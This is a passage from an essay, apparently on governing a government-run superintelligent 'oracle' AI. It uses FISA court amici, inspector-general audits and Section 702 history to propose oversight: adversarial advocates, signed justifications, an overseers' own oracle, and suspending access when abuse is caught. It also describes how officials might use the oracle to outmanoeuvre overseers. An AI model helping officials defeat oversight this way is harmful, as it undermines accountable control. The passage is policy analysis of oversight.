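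Someone should also argue against the government in each case that needs a separate order. A 2015 law requires the surveillance court to appoint an outside lawyer, called an amicus, when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the court finds this inappropriate. The Intercept (2015) identified the first amicus as Preston Burton, a defence lawyer known for representing accused spies. The FISA courts appointed an amicus seven times in 2024.

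An amicus can change a surveillance court's decision. When the government wanted to use Section 702 to vet people entering the country, an amicus warned that this could expose the identities of Americans, and the court limited what the NSA could pass on. The Volokh Conspiracy post suggests the limits may be excessive, which indicates that they have some effect. But the judges decide when to appoint an amicus, and the amicus has no right to appeal. An oracle court's advocate would need that right and the ability to question the oracle about the government's claims.

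Auditors need a written statement to check against the facts. The pseudonymous blogger Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, points out that Horowitz could count the errors in Page's case because the FBI had sworn to a written application. An FBI search of the Section 702 database leaves only a log entry. Officials who put a sensitive question to an oracle should therefore have to sign a statement of why they need the answer, so that an auditor can later compare it with how they used the answer.

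The overseers would also need an oracle of their own, because without one they could be in Rockefeller's position. They could ask it whether a month of harmless-looking questions were part of a plan to rig an election. But if they used the government's copy, the government could see their questions and perhaps alter the answers. A separate copy would be safer, but it would also give the overseers great power, so judges would have to limit them to questions about oversight and read their logs.

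### Asking how to defeat the overseers

A government could use its adviser against its own overseers. A list of forbidden questions would cover the crudest requests, such as how to blackmail a senator. But government lawyers could legitimately ask how to word an application so that a judge would approve it, or whether existing law already permitted something they wanted to do.

Government lawyers have won court approval for broad surveillance without a superintelligent adviser. In the telephone records case, they argued that almost everyone's records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations because a few might prove useful. The surveillance court accepted this argument for years, and nobody was there to oppose it. With such an adviser, government lawyers could probably find better arguments and choose the one most likely to persuade a particular judge.

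Giving the advocate an equally capable oracle would help most with claims that people can check, such as whether a document supports a stated fact. It would help less with a dispute over what a law means, because the judge might receive two strong machine-written arguments and have no reliable way to tell which was right.

The government could also keep trying. Suppose officials make 20 attempts to get an answer they should not have, and overseers have an independent 90 per cent chance of catching each attempt. If the officials suffer no consequences when caught, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 88 per cent. If the overseers suspend the government's access the first time they catch an attempt, that chance falls to 10 per cent, because the officials succeed only if their first attempt goes unnoticed.

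The power to suspend access would therefore matter as much as the ability to detect abuse. The CIA employees who searched the Senate's computers faced no such penalty. To enforce a suspension, the overseers would need either physical control of the machine or operators who would obey them rather than the president.

### Evidence that oversight changes conduct

Oversight has still had real effects. After the Church Committee's investigation, the government could no longer legally wiretap Americans for intelligence purposes on the president's word alone. The telephone programme ended. In 2015, six months after the CIA summary appeared, the Senate voted 78 to 21 to restrict all agencies to the interrogation methods in an army manual, and the restriction became law. President Obama had already imposed the same restriction by executive order, but a later president could have revoked that order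 without Congress.

The FBI and the Justice Department accepted all ten recommendations in Horowitz's 2021 audit and had already carried out five by the time he published it, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. The fall in FBI searches is stronger evidence, because it shows that agents changed their behaviour. The programme remained useful despite the fall. The privacy board's staff reported that almost two thirds of the president's daily intelligence briefings in 2025 contained information from Section 702.

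These successes depended partly on the government's need for money from Congress and messages from private companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reports that in April some telecommunications companies indicated they might stop helping if Section 702 expired, because they could face legal liability. Clayton raised the same concern in November. The companies want a court order for their own protection, which gives the judges some power over the agencies.

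A government that owned its oracle and employed the operators could question it without an outside company's help. If a company or consortium ran the oracle, a law could make the operator criminally liable for answering certain questions without a judge's order, which would give the operator its own reason to insist on seeing one.
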